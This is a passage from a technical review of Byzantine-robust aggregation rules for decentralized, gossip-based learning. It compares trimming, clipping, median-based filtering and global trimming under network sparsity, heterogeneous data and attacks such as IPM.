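However, mixing would not help on the dumbbell. With $f = 1$, the node at the link combines ten models from its own group with one from the other group. Once the groups have drifted apart, the ten nearest models to any model from its own group are the ten from that group, so the outside model enters none of their averages. Ten of the 11 mixed models are then identical, and the median returns the average of the node's own group. Mixing reduces the harm from heterogeneity within a neighbourhood, but it can stop separated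 groups from influencing each other at all.

Allouah and colleagues developed and tested the method for a server. Li and colleagues also include it in their server experiments.

### A second link between the groups

When He and colleagues added a second random link to the dumbbell, raising the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, gossip averaging and ClippedGossip learned faster, but the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Mozi stayed at 50%. This suggests that slow communication was not the main cause of the trimmed mean's failure. All three rules exceeded 50% when the extra link was combined with bucketing, which stopped them from discarding what came through it.

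Suppose the nodes do no training, every node in group A holds 0, every node in group B holds 1, and $b = 1$. With trimming, three well-placed links between the groups are then enough to move all of A towards B, but two never are. If two links end at the same node in A, that node receives two 1s, drops one and moves towards B. The other nodes in A receive only one unusual value, and they drop it. If a third link connects B to another node in A, that node also starts to move. The rest of A then receives two unusual values and can drop only one, so the whole group moves.

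Adding links may be impossible if the sensors are too far apart, and a new neighbour may be malicious.

### Clipping around the node's own model

ClippedGossip makes use of the one model that a node can trust, its own. The node starts from that model and moves a limited distance towards each neighbour:

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\mathrm{Clip}(x_j^t - x_i^t,\ \tau_i)$$

The clipping radius $\tau_i$ limits an outlier's influence but does not remove it, which targets the loss of honest but unusual models.

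On the dumbbell graph without attackers, ClippedGossip was the only robust rule that spread information roughly as well as gossip averaging. In the test with four nodes and one number, where the median and the trimmed mean made no progress, ClippedGossip's error stayed small while $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$ was below a threshold and grew above it. Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours.

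Clipping cannot make up for a very poorly connected network. When He and colleagues added dissensus attackers at both ends of the dumbbell's link and increased their weight, accuracy fell sharply. At high weights, the average of all honest models was less accurate than the average within each group, a sign that the groups had separated again.

If all nodes use the same radius, clipping also removes a source of bias. Suppose two linked nodes hold 0 and 10, with weight 0.5 on the link and a radius of 1. Their clipped steps are equal and opposite, so they move to 0.5 and 9.5 and their average stays at 5. In *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026) prove that the steps also cancel across whole networks with symmetric weights. With trimming, the steps may not cancel, because one node may drop a neighbour's value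 while the neighbour keeps that node's value.

Dezhboro and colleagues combine clipping with two other changes. The first is gradient tracking, in which each node exchanges a running estimate of the network's average gradient along with its model. The second is that each node ignores suspicious neighbours at random in some rounds, and does so more often the further a neighbour's messages are from its own. The version they tested lets old information fade to keep attacks from building up in the gradient estimate.

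On MNIST without a server, this method had the highest accuracy under sign flipping, ALIE and IPM, and it beat the trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points. The experiment compares the full method with the trimmed mean, so clipping may not account for all of the improvement. Nodes must send two vectors per round instead of one, and the proofs require a strongly convex average loss.

### Discarding differences or shortening them

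Gaucher and colleagues compared two difference-based rules. One drops the $f$ longest differences and adds up the rest, much like trimming but with whole models instead of single parameters. The other, CS+, which they prefer, only shortens the longest differences. The comparison therefore tests fairly directly whether discarding is the problem.

The MNIST experiment used the same two groups of 13 honest nodes as the test of agreement, with between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours per node. CS+ performed well after 300 rounds. The rule that drops differences, ClippedGossip and a method that removes outliers one by one were less robust. The gap was clearest under the spectral heterogeneity attack.

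This matches the order the theory predicts. The network's algebraic connectivity is 16, so CS+ is guaranteed to tolerate three Byzantine neighbours per node, but the dropping rule is guaranteed to tolerate only one. No rule can have a guarantee of this kind against eight or more.

The result supports shortening differences over discarding them, but the comparison did not include the two coordinate-wise rules, and each MNIST run used a single random seed. ClippedGossip also shortens differences and still did worse than CS+, so the choice of radius matters too. Like trimming, CS+ needs an upper bound on $f$.

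The network was also dense, with each honest node linked to 20 of the other 25. Gaucher and colleagues also tested random networks of 20 honest nodes. In the sparsest of these, a node had on average about five honest neighbours and four Byzantine ones, a combination well outside any guarantee based on algebraic connectivity.

### The median as a reference point

The median can also serve to judge models instead of replacing them. WFAgg, the method of Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues, works as follows for a node that receives eight models and assumes that two are malicious:

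1. The node computes the coordinate-wise median of the eight models.
2. A distance filter accepts the five models closest to the median.
3. A direction filter accepts the five models that point most nearly the same way as the median.
4. A time filter accepts models that have changed by a normal amount since the previous round. It starts only after three rounds.
5. The node averages the models that at least two filters accept, with more weight for those that pass all three. It gives this average a weight of 0.8 and its own model 0.2.

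This modification targets the way the median combines values from different models and uses only the middle ones. The table gives accuracy on MNIST for honest nodes with two malicious neighbours. The last row shows results with the two median-based filters replaced by Multi-Krum, which picks models that are close to one another, and a clustering method that keeps the larger of two groups.

| Method | No attack | Noise | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 |
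|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFAgg | 95.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Distance filter only | 95.0% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Direction filter only | 95.1% | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Other filters instead of the median-based ones | 95.7% | 56.8% | 95.4% | 94.7% |

The unmodified median reached 93.0% under noise, 89.2% under IPM with ε = 0.5 and 92.0% with ε = 100. WFAgg thus removes nearly all the damage from these attacks. The filters complement each other. The direction filter fails under noise, probably because the noise changes a model's size more than its direction, but it is the better of the two under IPM. The other filters' poor result under noise suggests that the median is a good reference point, even where it is mediocre as the final aggregate.

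These conditions are favourable, however, because the data are IID, the nodes know the correct value of $f$, and the attack reverses the direction of whole models, which a direction filter easily detects. The figures come from runs of only ten rounds and are averaged over three nodes, so differences of about a point mean little.

The filters could do harm when data is heterogeneous. Both median-based filters always reject three of the eight models, even if every neighbour is honest. A node with unusual data may produce a model far from the median and lose all influence. Filtering also slows agreement, because different nodes accept different models. WFAgg's nodes agreed better than nodes using Multi-Krum, but worse than nodes using rules that only average.

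### Trimming over the whole network

Local trimming can fail because a value that is common in the network may be rare in one neighbourhood. van Elst, Colin and Clémençon (2025), in *Robust Distributed Estimation*, remove this cause with GoTrim, a gossip algorithm that estimates the trimmed mean of all the nodes' values. Each node starts with one number:

1. Copies of the numbers travel through the network as linked nodes swap them at random.
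2. Each node records how often a passing number is smaller than its own. This gives an estimate of its rank in the whole network.
3. A node whose estimated rank is among the lowest or highest gives its own number a weight of zero. The others give theirs a weight above zero.
4. The nodes find the average of the weighted numbers by gossip averaging, and correct it whenever a rank estimate changes.

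In the stalemate between two groups of ten nodes, one holding 0 and the other 1, trimming the two lowest and two highest values across the whole network leaves eight 0s and eight 1s, which average to the correct 0.5. Local trimming therefore causes the stalemate. Global trimming would still discard the value of a single node with unusual data.

GoTrim assumes that only the data is corrupted, so a node may start with a wrong number but must then follow the protocol. A Byzantine node could pass on false numbers or keep sending the same one in the averaging step, as the lazy attacker does. No extension of GoTrim could withstand such nodes on every network, because the two-clique proof applies to any algorithm.

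The expected error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but more slowly in poorly connected networks. In tests on a grid of 500 nodes, 10% of which held corrupted numbers, GoTrim soon beat the plain average and approached the true trimmed mean. It also worked on temperature readings from 105 sensors in Basel. Van Elst and colleagues show that ClippedGossip with a fixed radius eventually converges to the corrupted average in this setting. This happens because its symmetric clipping preserves the average of all values, including the corrupted ones.

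These experiments have not yet included training a model this way, which could require many exchanges. The ranking tests ran for 80,000 exchanges, or about 320 per node, to rank a single number. A neural network would need a separate ranking for every parameter, and the values change after each training step.

### Which changes have faced IPM

IPM on a sparse network is the case that combines the weaknesses of the two rules, but few of these studies test it.

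| Change | IPM without a server? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Yes, but not tested separately | Part of the training in several studies |
| Bucketing | No | Dumbbell without attackers |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | No | Server only |
| Second link | No | Dumbbell without attackers |
| ClippedGossip | Yes | Small-world network and torus, heterogeneous MNIST |
| Clipping with gradient tracking | Yes | MNIST |
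| CS+ and dropping differences | Yes | Mainly well-connected groups, heterogeneous data |
| WFAgg | Yes | Ring with eight neighbours per node, IID MNIST |
| GoTrim | No | Corrupted numbers, no model training |

ClippedGossip has the most relevant test because both of its networks were sparse and its data were heterogeneous. WFAgg's network was moderately sparse, but its data were IID.

These experiments also don't directly test the weakness in the original theorem, because both the attack used against WFAgg and the one used by Gaucher and colleagues reverse models instead of gradients. The second attack is much harder to filter out. The attackers add a negative multiple of the honest average to the target's own model, instead of sending the multiple alone, and search for the multiple that does the most damage to that node. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a trimming rule will remove a badly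 scaled attack, so that training looks as safe as if there were no attackers.
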